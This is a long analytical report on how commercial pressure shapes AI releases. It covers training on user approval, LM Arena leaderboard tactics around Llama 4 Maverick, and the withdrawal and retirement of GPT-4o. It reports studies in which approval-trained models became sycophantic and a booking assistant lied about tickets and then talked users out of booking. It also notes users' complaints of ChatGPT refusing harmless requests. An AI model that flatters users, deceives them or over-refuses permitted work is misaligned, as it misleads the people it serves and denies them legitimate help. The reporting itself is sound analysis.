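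### Useful feedback and tested remedies

User feedback is still valuable because users notice real mistakes. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026), models revising their answers fixed the problem in question significantly more often when they had a user's feedback than when they didn't. AI judges often failed to recognise these corrections and preferred the worse answer. A company that replaced user feedback with automated graders would lose some of its best information about errors.

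Complaints may be more useful than praise for training models. *DRIFT* (2025) describes a method that trains on signs of user dissatisfaction. These appeared in 12% of one collection of real conversations, while signs of satisfaction appeared in 5%. The resulting model outperformed commercial ones in the researchers' tests. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) also uses the content of complaints, so that a request for more detail teaches the model to give more detail. But its full title calls such feedback "noisy as a learning signal". People complain about unwelcome truths as well as errors, so training on complaints doesn't remove the incentive to flatter.

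The simplest remedy is to give approval less weight. In Meta's test, the moderate version put a third as much weight on hearts as the aggressive version. It never fell into repeated goodbyes and lost much less helpfulness, but its use of "bye" still rose about 60% as much. Lowering the weight removed the symptom people would notice but only part of the underlying shift.

Williams and colleagues tried adding ordinary safety examples to the training data. Harmful behaviour fell little even when these made up 75% of the data, but the model did better on safety tests. This is arguably worse than no remedy, because the better test results could reassure the people deciding on a launch. Using another AI model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking task, this stopped the assistant from lying about tickets, but it learned instead to talk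 people out of booking, for instance by questioning whether they wanted to travel in such weather.

A second reward signal for good behaviour may not be enough either. *Who's in Charge?* found that a preference model meant to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers did not reliably discourage disempowering ones.

The instructions given to AI judges can also affect how often a trained model agrees inappropriately. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with judges whose instructions either emphasised or played down values such as empathy and supportiveness. After 1,000 steps, emphasising these values had produced about 3 percentage points more inappropriate agreement than playing them down. The researchers chose these values because they were likely to cause the problem, so typical instructions should have a smaller effect. They also recommended checking and rebalancing preference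 data before training, but did not test this.

Training against sycophancy can also go too far. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) warns that a model trained to resist its users may stop accepting valid corrections from them. For example, a doctor who tells an assistant that it has misread a dosage needs it to accept the correction.

Long-term measures remain the least tested idea. Han and colleagues found it much harder to predict from a single answer whether a user will come back than whether they will send a heart. Williams and colleagues tried rewards over as many as ten turns of conversation, but the training was too unstable for them to learn much from it.

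### What experiments can say about a release

These studies make OpenAI's explanation of HH believable. Meta's experiment shows that giving modest weight to a popular emoji reaction in training can change a model's manner and make it less helpful, even as users respond more warmly. But the studies can't establish what happened in HH, and most of them used models far smaller than GPT-4o.

Williams and colleagues had already published their results when OpenAI launched HH, so the company had access to at least one public warning about training models on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

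None of these experiments tested how companies decide which model to release. Meta's A/B test measured how each version performed, but Meta still had to decide whether 280 more hearts per million answers were worth a 16% drop in helpfulness. A company short of users might decide differently from one with a comfortable lead. Researchers could test this by giving product managers identical results for a new model, telling half of them that a rival will launch next week, and comparing their decisions. However, managers might be more cautious in a hypothetical exercise than when their own revenue is at stake.

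## Public preference leaderboards and Llama 4

Companies also learn what people like from public votes on LM Arena, a website that began as Chatbot Arena in 2023. Anyone can compare answers from two anonymous AI models and vote for the better one. The site ranks models publicly by these votes, and companies quote their positions when they launch a model. In April 2025 Meta took second place with a version of Llama 4 that differed from the one it released.

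### How votes become a ranking

*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng et al., 2024) describes the method. A visitor types any question, and the site chooses two models to answer side by side. The visitor picks the better answer, declares a tie or says both are bad, and only then learns the models' names.

LM Arena ranks models using the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952, because counting wins would favour models that happened to face weak opponents. The method gives each model a score and assumes that the chance of one beating another depends only on the difference between their scores. On the usual scale, and leaving ties aside, a model with score A beats a model with score B with probability 1/(1 + 10^(−(A − B)/400)). LM Arena computes the scores that best fit all the votes.

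| A's lead over B | Votes A should win |
|---|---|
| 10 points | 51% |
| 50 points | 57% |
| 100 points | 64% |
| 200 points | 76% |

The method can compare two models even if no one has voted on them head to head. If A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100, then A should win about 76% of votes against C. But this works only if people keep asking similar questions. If the site retired a model before visitors turned to harder coding problems, its score still reflects the easier questions.

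Leaderboard scores only compare models with each other, so they can't show whether users are satisfied with any of them. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyzes almost 1.3 million votes on pairs of models that didn't change between May 2023 and August 2024. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.7 percentage points a month. It also rose among returning voters, even after controlling for the difficulty of their questions. But in 2024, when most of the voting took place, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner stayed flat.

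The share of "both are bad" votes across the whole site barely changed, rising from 19.4% to 20.6%. Yet a typical model from the end of the period would be expected to score about 78% against one from the beginning. Companies had to improve their models a lot just to keep visitors about as satisfied as before. If people's standards rise with the best models they have tried, as Chen and colleagues suggest, a company that releases no new models loses approval every time a rival releases one.

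### Why companies care

A high rank gives a company free publicity, based on votes from people who didn't know whose model they were judging. In a December 2025 memo to OpenAI's staff, Sam Altman named the top of LM Arena as a goal. Competition for first place can be very close. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) notes that Google took it on 14 November 2024, OpenAI took it on 20 November, and Google regained it the next day with another version of Gemini. It adds that a company often finishes development with several candidates, each better at different things, and that a clear lead on a leaderboard can determine which one it releases.

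OpenAI tested GPT-4o anonymously on LM Arena before launching it in May 2024. Schechner and colleagues reported that the early versions that had gained so little on internal tests did far better than expected with the site's voters. After the launch, GPT-4o reached first place with record scores.

The LM Arena trial showed that what OpenAI had learned from ChatGPT's users also appealed to other people, and the later jump in daily users suggests that the trial predicted popularity well. But it was a poor check on the training, because LM Arena asks people to choose between responses, and OpenAI had trained the model to win that kind of comparison. OpenAI's internal "win rate" came from similar comparisons, so doing well on both was less reassuring than it looked. It isn't known whether a bad result would have delayed the launch.

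Presentation also influences voters. In August 2024, the research organisation behind the site estimated how much of each model's score came from the length of its answers and from headings, bold type and lists (LMSYS, 2024). When it removed that effect, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini, two smaller models from OpenAI and xAI, fell below most frontier models, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose substantially. A clearly laid-out answer is often easier to use, so voters weren't necessarily mistaken, but a company can add bullet points much more easily than it can improve a model's reasoning.

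### The two Mavericks

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick on 5 April 2025 as an open-weight model, which developers can download and run themselves. In its announcement, Meta advertised a score of 1417 on LM Arena for an "experimental chat version". That score put this version above GPT-4o and just below Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Researchers who read the fine print found that Meta had submitted a version "optimized for conversationality" to the leaderboard, and that this version wasn't available to the public. The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025) quotes Willison, who had been impressed by the model's second-place ranking: "I can't even use the model that they got a high score on."

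Meta hadn't broken any explicit rule, but LM Arena said that Meta's reading of its policy "did not match what we expect from model providers" and that Meta should have made the customisation clearer. According to the statement Willison quotes, LM Arena published more than 2,000 of the model's contests, added the public version to the site and promised to tighten its rules.

In the published contests, the experimental version gave long, heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* reports that this version dropped in the ranking when the organisers adjusted for style, emotional tone and emoji. The public version ranked 35th when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, about it that spring.

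Meta first explained that it experimented with "all types of custom variants". It denied a separate rumour that it had trained Llama 4 on test questions, and attributed the uneven quality users noticed to software that still needed stabilising. Zuckerberg was franker in Patel's interview, *Mark Zuckerberg*. He said it had been "relatively easy" to tune a version of Maverick that could come near the top, and that the released version had no such tuning. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times in January 2026 that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. LeCun was leaving on bad terms, but his account agrees with Zuckerberg's on the use of different models.

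So the ranking influenced the model that Meta showed to voters, but apparently not the one it released. There is circumstantial evidence of commercial pressure. Meta had reportedly postponed Llama 4 several times because the model fell short of internal expectations, which were especially high after DeepSeek's success. A high score would have helped reassure people about the delayed launch. The delays also suggest that Meta was willing to hold back a model it thought too weak.

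Zuckerberg added that optimising too much for such rankings "has led us astray", because it hadn't produced the most usage or the best feedback in Meta's own assistant. He had an obvious reason to play down a ranking in which his model was 35th. GPT-4o also seems to be a counterexample, since it did well with both LM Arena's voters and ChatGPT's users. One possible explanation is that OpenAI had trained on its own customers' choices, whereas LM Arena's visitors are often developers with unusual interests. Singh and colleagues note that in one sample of 33,000 of their questions, dozens were about Star Trek and none mentioned Chaucer. Zuckerberg's preferred benchmark, "user value in Meta AI", was judged by what people say they want and what they choose, so it still measures approval, but from a more relevant audience.

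### Submitting the best of many

Maverick drew attention to the wider practice of testing unreleased models on LM Arena under false names. The site publishes a score only for a model that becomes publicly available. Singh and colleagues counted 27 private models from Meta and ten from Google on the main site in the run-up to Llama 4. They identified the makers by asking the models who had built them, so the counts are approximate. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, an AI company that competes on the site.

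Publishing only the best of several results inflates a model's score because it hides the unlucky ones. Suppose a company submits identical copies of a model whose true score is 1,300, and luck in the voting makes each measured score either 10 points too high or 10 too low, with equal chances. A single copy scores 1,300 on average. With two copies, at least one scores 1,310 three times in four, so the better result averages 1,305. With five copies, the best result averages just over 1,309.

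Cohere tested this on the live site with two identical copies of a small model, which scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between. LMArena objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the identical copies' margins of error overlapped, so the gap was statistical noise. LMArena was right, but a company that publishes only its highest score benefits from that noise.

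The two sides disagreed more seriously about the size of the gain. In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, testing 20 versions raised the best score by about 50 points, although a summary elsewhere in their paper gives a gain of about 100 points from testing only ten. In LM Arena's simulation, the gain was about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. An 11-point gain would raise a model's win rate against an equal opponent from 50% to 51.6%, and this advantage shrinks as new visitors vote.

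Most of the difference comes from what each simulation counts. In a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, LM Arena complained that the larger estimate mixed lucky measurements with real differences between versions, and that its size depended on how much the researchers assumed the versions varied. LM Arena has the better argument about luck, at least once a model has thousands of votes. But a company announces its score at launch, before many of the new votes have arrived. LM Arena partly accepted this, and planned that if a company had tested more than ten models in parallel, its score would be marked "provisional" until 2,000 new votes came in.

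LM Arena saw no problem with the real differences, since "helping select the best model is part of a benchmark's job". But the best model on this leaderboard is the one that wins the most votes. A company that tries 27 versions and keeps the winner selects for what pleases voters, much as it would by training on their votes. It can also overtake a rival that submits only one model, even if its own models are weaker on average. Willison found the reply disappointing because it did not address this incentive to submit dozens of models and publish the winner.

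LM Arena denied favouring large companies. It said any developer could test as many versions as the site had capacity for, under a policy public since March 2024, and that Cohere itself had tested nine that year. Singh and colleagues found no private models from academic laboratories and thought only some developers had known about the option. Large companies also have more candidates to test, so equal rules would still have given them more attempts.

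### Who gets the data

Every contest also gives a company free data on what people ask. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of the site's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models shared 29.7%. LM Arena replied that open models made up 40.9%, not the 8.8% it said the paper had claimed. The disagreement is mostly over which models count as open, because the 8.8% covers only fully open-source models. Adding open-weight models brings it to almost 39%. LM Arena said it showed the strongest models more often to give visitors a better experience.

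To test how useful the data is, the researchers trained three copies of a small model, changing only how many of the training examples came from LM Arena. They compared the copies with one of Meta's small models on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions from the site.

| Training examples from LM Arena | Contests won on ArenaHard | Score on a general knowledge test |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
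| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose by 112% in relative terms, while general knowledge fell slightly. LM Arena objected that an AI judge had decided these contests, so the results don't reliably show how people would vote. ArenaHard predicts the site's ranking very well for ordinary models. It may predict less well for a model trained on the same kind of questions, just as Meta's heart predictor might fail on a model trained to score well on it. The experiment is good evidence that a company can prepare for LM Arena without making its model more knowledgeable, but weaker evidence of how many places the model would gain.

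### Do shared rankings make models alike?

If every company competes for the same votes, their models might become interchangeable. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) examines whether this happened, using the scores of 422 models from 59 organisations between March 2024 and September 2026. It also presents a mathematical model in which developers divide their investment among skills to win as many comparisons as possible. In that model, developers with similar strengths can end up with similar products, but one with a particular advantage may do better by specialising.

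Models on LM Arena converged in overall strength between July 2024 and September 2026. The gap between the leader and the tenth-ranked model shrank by 53%, and the gap between the leader and the fiftieth shrank by 66%. Developers also improved most in the categories where they had been behind. For every additional 10 points by which a developer trailed the best rival in a category such as coding, its next release tended to gain 4.8 more points in that category.

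The models kept some of their distinct strengths. Relative to their own overall level, Google's and Meta's models did well in creative writing and long conversations and less well in coding and mathematics. In 29 of 104 combinations of developer and category, the developer's models stayed on the same side of their overall level in every quarter. Total specialisation rose at first and later fell, so the models may still become more alike.

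Raman and colleagues don't claim that the leaderboard caused any of this. Customer complaints about poor code could also have played a part, as could engineers taking their methods with them when they change jobs. Scores by category also don't measure whether models answer in a similar style. Two models could score differently in mathematics and creative writing even if both had learned to give the long, cheerful answers that helped the experimental Maverick.

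In a crowded ranking, a small gain moves a model past more rivals, which makes tuning for votes more tempting. Customers, however, seem willing to choose models that don't rank first. On OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, 70% of measured use went to models within 150 points of LM Arena's leader. That use also spread across more model developers. Their effective number, a measure that gives little weight to tiny shares, grew 2.7-fold between January 2025 and August 2026. OpenRouter covers only part of the market.

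## The return of GPT-4o and OpenAI's code red

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which handled people in distress more safely, but many users found it cold. OpenAI responded to their complaints by bringing GPT-4o back within days. That autumn, with Google catching up, OpenAI's managers told staff to win more users. In February 2026 the company retired GPT-4o despite a second protest.

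### Removed and restored within a week

OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August and described it as "less effusively agreeable" than GPT-4o, Schechner and colleagues reported. The week before, the company had acknowledged in a blog post that GPT-4o sometimes "fell short in recognizing signs of delusion or emotional dependency". OpenAI also wanted to simplify ChatGPT, which had offered a confusing list of models. Many users never switched from the default, GPT-4o. With GPT-5, ChatGPT would pick a suitable model for each prompt.

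Willison (2025) pointed out in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* that there was no notice period. Accounts lost GPT-4o and several other models as soon as they received GPT-5. When OpenAI held a question-and-answer session on Reddit, users complained about this more than anything else. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes in which a user accused OpenAI of a bait-and-switch and said GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression.

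On 8 August Altman replied, "ok, we hear you all on 4o". He said OpenAI would restore the model for Plus subscribers and decide how long to keep it by watching how much they used it. By 12 August all paying users had it back, and Altman had promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal.

The cause of this decision is unusually clear. OpenAI removed GPT-4o, users objected, and about a day later Altman gave their objections as the reason for restoring it. Without the protest, the model would almost certainly have stayed retired. OpenAI put it back on sale because people liked it, a week or so after admitting that it could fail vulnerable users.

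It's harder to say how much OpenAI feared losing money. *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* (Ticong, 2025) linked the reversal to cancelled subscriptions, but nobody has published a count. OpenAI restored GPT-4o only for paying users, which may have been meant to stop cancellations or just to avoid running an extra model for people who pay nothing.

In September, users discovered that ChatGPT could switch them to another model even if they had chosen the restored GPT-4o. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that OpenAI was testing a system that could switch to GPT-5 or a reasoning model in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation. Many subscribers had wanted GPT-4o back for these conversations, but they were also the ones in which it was most dangerous.

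### What users said they had lost

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examined 1,482 English posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o from 6 to 14 August. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, 13% described relying on it for work, and 6% did both. One user had a companion called Rui and wrote that without GPT-4o "he's not Rui". Another had used the model as a partner in a creative business and called its sudden loss a huge blow.

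Lai also argued that losing the choice of model turned private disappointment into a campaign about users' rights. Among posts complaining that OpenAI had taken away a choice, 31% used the language of rights, compared with 15% of other posts. But the evidence is weak, because the whole difference came from 31 posts with words such as "forced" or "imposed".

In a larger study, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) followed the movement for eight months, collecting 61,846 posts in 38 languages and sorting them with GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. Nearly 23,000 posts gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, and each could count towards up to two categories.

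| Reason for keeping GPT-4o | Share of posts that gave a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship | 37% |
| Its manner and the quality of its answers | 31% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29% |
| No equivalent replacement | 28% |
| Wider social and ethical concerns | 25% |
| Personalised help and shared history | 11% |

Both samples consist of people who felt strongly enough to post under a campaign's hashtag. The posts in Wu's sample came from 6,270 accounts, equivalent to about one in 130,000 of ChatGPT's weekly users at the time, and each account posted ten times on average. The studies explain why some people campaigned for GPT-4o, but they don't measure how many users missed it.

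They also can't show whether GPT-4o was good for the people who missed it. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a comparison of successive GPT models, suggests interpreting the protest as grief over a lost attachment rather than a reasoned judgement about lost abilities. It relays one researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions could lead them to oppose its removal, making their attachment itself a safety problem. That concern is fair but doesn't apply to everyone, since someone whose business depended on GPT-4o had a practical reason to object.

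### A safer model and a growth target

OpenAI grades the urgency of problems with its products as yellow, orange or red, according to Quartz's *Sam Altman sounds a code red warning as ChatGPT’s lead narrows*. It declared a "code orange" over sycophancy in the spring of 2025 and another over growth in October.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that Turley told staff OpenAI was facing "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the new, safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to the memo that set the goal of 5% more daily active users by the end of the year. Google's image generator, Nano Banana, had become a hit in August, and the Gemini app had briefly overtaken ChatGPT at the top of the app store.

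Independent evidence supports calling GPT-5 safer than GPT-4o. That October, the child-advocacy group Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford University compared the two models. Nina Vasan, who directs the Stanford laboratory that took part, said GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems and gave more specific advice. However, it couldn't detect harmful patterns over a long conversation. OpenAI said it had made its safeguards more reliable in long conversations.

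OpenAI also updated GPT-5 in October, with help from more than 170 mental health experts. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2025) reported that the update led to 65–80% fewer answers that fell short of the company's standards. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*, the share of answers that followed OpenAI's rules rose from 27% to 92% on test prompts about psychosis and from 77% to 91% on prompts about suicide.

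These are large improvements, but the starting scores make GPT-5 look worse than it was in everyday use. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* explains that the company built the tests around cases its existing models were handling badly. Choosing cases that the old models got wrong also favours any new model, even one that is different but no better. And the scores measure whether ChatGPT followed OpenAI's rules, which is easier to test than whether it helped people in distress.

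Platformer's *OpenAI is a normal company now* (2025) reported that making the model less sycophantic had reduced engagement and that ChatGPT's usage had been flat since the summer. OpenAI may have wanted some of that drop in engagement, since ChatGPT now encouraged people to take breaks during long sessions.

But GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in other ways. It selected models automatically, which made its answers less predictable. It also came out just before a successful launch by Google. In public question-and-answer sessions with Altman, users seemed most upset about ChatGPT refusing harmless requests. A safer model also isn't necessarily less popular. People in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment preferred GPT-5.2 to GPT-4o, though they had no long history of confiding in either model.

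### Warmer personalities and the adult mode

In mid-October Altman wrote that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and could make ChatGPT friendlier again. Users could choose a personality such as "candid", "quirky" or "friendly", and OpenAI later added controls for warmth and enthusiasm.

This partly solved a problem from April, when OpenAI had to give everyone the same personality along with the same coding ability. The risk is that the people most drawn to constant validation will choose the settings that come closest to it. This risk depends largely on whether a friendly ChatGPT still disagrees with its users, since experiments by Cheng and colleagues suggest that an assistant's tone matters less than whether it takes the user's side.

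Altman also announced that verified adults would be able to have erotic conversations with ChatGPT. In 2021, after the internal argument over Replika, OpenAI had barred developers from using its models for adult content. When people criticised the new plan, Altman said that OpenAI was not the "moral police of the world", as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported in *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’*. In December Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, said the feature would arrive in the first quarter of 2026.

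In March 2026 OpenAI indefinitely shelved its plan to allow sexually explicit chats in ChatGPT, after two delays and objections from staff, advisers and investors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). The company wanted to study the effects of such chats and of emotional attachment before deciding, according to Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026). In September there was still no launch date, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

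An adult mode would probably have increased engagement, so the investors' opposition shows that commercial pressure doesn't always favour releasing more, since investors also have to worry about scandals and lawsuits. OpenAI closed its Sora video app the same week, so it may also have been cutting products that distracted from its main business.

### The code red of December 2025

On 1 December Altman declared a "code red" in a memo to staff. He called for a "surge" to improve ChatGPT, as Bloomberg Law reported in *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025).

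*Inside OpenAI's fragile lead in the AI race* (Kahn, Oreskovic and Clifford, 2025) describes what worried Sam Altman. The Gemini app had grown from 450 million monthly users in July to 650 million in October. Visits to ChatGPT's website fell in November, for the second time that year, to 5.8 billion. That was still more than four times Gemini's total, so OpenAI was reacting more to the trend than to the totals. Google's new model, Gemini 3, had also passed OpenAI's on LM Arena.

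OpenAI was more exposed to slower growth than Google was. It had signed computing deals worth up to $1.4 trillion, and Schechner and colleagues wrote that it might be unable to pay for them if rivals kept gaining.

Altman wanted ChatGPT to become faster, more reliable, more personalised and willing to answer a wider range of questions. The top priority was to improve the models through "better use of user signals". OpenAI would pause side projects such as Sora for eight weeks. It also delayed work on advertising, shopping, AI agents and a daily news digest called Pulse. By delaying advertising and shopping, Altman was putting off revenue to protect ChatGPT's popularity.

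Schechner and colleagues reported that this also meant taking sides in an argument inside the company. Simo and the chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, wanted more resources for ChatGPT. Researchers were more interested in reasoning models, which work through hard problems step by step but can be too slow for everyday tasks such as drafting an email. An OpenAI spokeswoman denied any conflict, saying the company planned to spread the benefits of AGI through wide use of its products.

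The order to use more user signals is striking because OpenAI had blamed April's sycophantic update on giving too much weight to user feedback. The company responded that it balances such feedback with expert review, several safety systems and extensive testing, so that ChatGPT can become warmer "without it becoming overly agreeable".

Both the order and the reassurance could be sincere, but the company didn't disclose how much weight it would give the feedback, so the reassurance is hard to check. The memo is strong evidence that managers wanted to train on user approval to compete with Google, but it doesn't show that the resulting models flattered people more.

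The "code red" was also less alarming than its name suggests. OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, said in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says* (2025) that the company had declared several before to focus staff on one goal. An employee who worked on ChatGPT told Kahn and colleagues that the mood was focused rather than panicked.

### GPT-5.2 and the request for more time

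OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, ten days after the memo. People familiar with the matter told Schechner and colleagues that some employees had asked for a delay to give the company "more time to make it better", and that executives had overruled them. The executives hoped the model would give OpenAI new momentum, especially with programmers and business customers.

As reported, the disagreement was about quality. The employees may also have had safety improvements in mind, but the account includes no unfinished safety test or unresolved danger. This differs from the cases of GPT-4o and o3, whose safety tests were hurried. Platformer noted that, according to OpenAI, GPT-5.2 made fewer factual errors than its predecessor and responded better to prompts about suicide and self-harm.

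Simo told reporters that GPT-5.2 had been in development for months and that its timing wasn't directly related to the code red, although the extra staff and attention had helped. The model must have taken OpenAI more than ten days to build, but executives could still have chosen to launch it in December instead of January, when it was nearly finished, because Google was gaining. The overruled request shows that a later date was an option. The evidence that competition determined the date is weaker, since nobody has described what the executives said when they refused the request.

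Users who missed GPT-4o found GPT-5.2 cold as well. On 10 February 2026 OpenAI updated GPT-5.2 Instant, the version for everyday questions, to improve its style. The update is only weak evidence that the employees had been right to want more time, because OpenAI often adjusts its models' style.

### The end of GPT-4o

On 29 January 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, giving users two weeks' notice after Altman had promised plenty. It said that it had used feedback from users to improve the personalities of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

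The announcement didn't mention harm, but officials said in internal meetings that they were dropping GPT-4o partly because they found it hard to contain its potential for harmful outcomes, according to To Vima's *Inside OpenAI’s decision to kill the AI model that people loved*, a republished Wall Street Journal article. In October, Altman had said in a public question-and-answer session that GPT-4o was harming some users, but had promised to keep it available to paying adults, at least for the time being.

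Supporters protested again. More than 20,000 people signed petitions, and thousands of messages about GPT-4o filled the live chat when Altman appeared on a podcast. Brandon Estrella, a marketer in Arizona, said the model had talked him out of a suicide attempt and called its removal "evil". The Human Line Project, a support group for people harmed by chatbots, said the retirement was overdue. It had collected 300 cases of chatbot-related delusions, and most involved GPT-4o.

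OpenAI went ahead with retiring GPT-4o, but business customers could use it in their own customised chatbots until 3 April, and some versions remained available to developers. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, reported that some users tried to recreate their companions through the developers' service.

### Why protest worked only once

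The second protest failed even though Wu's count of #keep4o posts peaked around the February retirement, above its August level. Other circumstances had changed more than the volume of posts since August.

| | August 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's audience | Most users, by default | 0.1% of users a day, all of them paying |
| Notice | None | Two weeks |
| Replacement | GPT-5, with a colder manner | GPT-5.2, with settings for warmth |
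| Lawsuits | Adam Raine's parents sued that month | A California judge consolidated 13 cases |
| Outcome | Restored for subscribers within days | Retired |

The size of GPT-4o's audience probably mattered most. In August the model had been ChatGPT's default for 451 days, and OpenAI couldn't tell how many people used it from preference rather than habit, or how many subscribers might leave. The company then tracked usage, as Altman had planned, and by January it knew that few people would go out of their way to use the model.

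The 0.1% of users who chose GPT-4o still amounted to about 100,000 people by Quiroz-Gutierrez's estimate, which assumed 100 million daily users, while the Journal thought it could be hundreds of thousands. If 800,000 people each paid $20 a month and all of them cancelled, OpenAI would lose $192 million a year, which is small next to its computing bills. OpenAI's growth target in October had been 5%, fifty times this group's share of users, so keeping them happy could do little to meet it.

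The figure also understates how much people liked GPT-4o, because OpenAI had made the model harder to use. Only subscribers could choose it, and they had to select it from a submenu for every new chat. OpenAI's subscriber figures suggest that one in eighteen of the users it counted was paying. If so, roughly 1.8% of the people who could choose GPT-4o did so on a given day. The safety system also moved some emotional conversations from GPT-4o to other models, which gave subscribers less reason to select it.

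Few protesters seemed ready to switch to a rival. Only 2% of the posts Wu could interpret were mainly about alternatives or ways to switch, perhaps because people attached to one particular model didn't think another company could replace it. Complaints put less commercial pressure on a company if the customers stay.

Meanwhile, keeping GPT-4o had become legally riskier. Lawyers for the people suing OpenAI said their cases had pushed it to act. They have an interest in saying so, but their claim fits what officials said internally about harm. OpenAI had known about GPT-4o's problems in August and restored it anyway, so knowledge of the harm can't by itself explain the different outcome in February. By then, OpenAI had more lawsuits to worry about and risked losing far fewer users.

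## Claude Code and engineers as users

The people who campaigned to keep GPT-4o had no part in OpenAI's decisions. By contrast, the first devoted users of Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for writing software, were engineers and researchers who build Anthropic's models. The people deciding whether to launch it had a chart showing how many of those colleagues used it each day.

### How a side project spread

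Boris Cherny joined Anthropic from Meta in September 2024. He confirmed in an interview with Platformer's Casey Newton, *Claude Code's creator on the end of the software engineer*, that nobody had told him to build a coding product. Newton's fiancé works at Anthropic. Cherny wanted to learn how outside developers connect their programs to Claude, so he wrote a small chat program. It ran in a terminal, the text window where programmers type commands, so he wouldn't have to design an interface.

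He then let Claude run commands on his computer and asked it what music he was listening to. Claude wrote a short script to look it up in his music player, which Cherny said he wouldn't have thought of doing. He said on The Light Cone, a podcast from the startup investor Y Combinator, that he began giving the first prototype to his team about two days after finishing it. The next day he found the engineer who sat across from him already writing code with it.

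In November Cherny's team released a version to the rest of the company's engineers. Gergely Orosz, who interviewed Cherny and two colleagues, reported in *How Claude Code is built* (2025) that about 20% of those engineers used it on the first day and 50% by the fifth.

Around the end of the year, Anthropic's leaders met to decide whether to launch the tool publicly. The chart of daily active users inside the company was almost vertical, and Dario Amodei asked whether Cherny was forcing engineers to use the tool. Cherny replied that he had only posted about it and colleagues had told each other. He has also told this story in Bloomberg's *The Surprise Hit That Made Anthropic Into an AI Juggernaut* (2026) and The Pragmatic Engineer's *Building Claude Code with Boris Cherny* (2026). The versions agree, but they all rely on Cherny's memory, and he has good reason to be proud of the chart.

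Amodei was right to ask, because heavy use is weak evidence of satisfaction if people have no choice. Anthropic seems not to have ordered its engineers to use Claude Code, but they did push one another towards AI tools. A reviewer rejected Cherny's first pull request (a proposed change to shared code) because he had written it by hand, and told him to use Clyde, a slow and clumsy predecessor of Claude Code.

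Staff also paid nothing for Claude Code, however much they used it. In an interview for Latent Space's *Claude Code*, Cherny said some colleagues were using thousands of dollars' worth a day. Cat Wu, the product manager, put the average cost at about $6 a day per active user. People use a free tool for jobs they wouldn't pay for, so the internal chart probably overstated its value to staff.

The chart was better evidence that people wanted a tool like Claude Code than that the tool was already good at writing software. Cherny told The Light Cone that in late 2024 "the model was not very good at coding yet". Engineers mostly used it to run routine commands, manage servers and write unit tests, which check that small parts of a program work. In February 2025, when outsiders could first try Claude Code, it still wrote only about 10% of Cherny's code. He says Anthropic designs its products for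 the model it expects to have in six months.

### Whether to share it

Anthropic debated whether to release Claude Code. The argument for keeping it internal was that it made the company's own engineers more productive. Presumably, rivals' engineers would become more productive too if they could buy it.

Keeping the tool secret would have protected only part of that advantage, though. Cherny had built it on the same Claude API that any outside developer could pay to use, so a competent one could have made something similar. Companies such as Cursor were already selling popular coding tools.

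In the 2025 Latent Space interview, Cherny said the team released Claude Code because it had watched the chart climb for days, concluded that "there's something here" and wanted outsiders to try it. Another reason he gave was that Anthropic wanted to learn how people use agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with tools such as a terminal.

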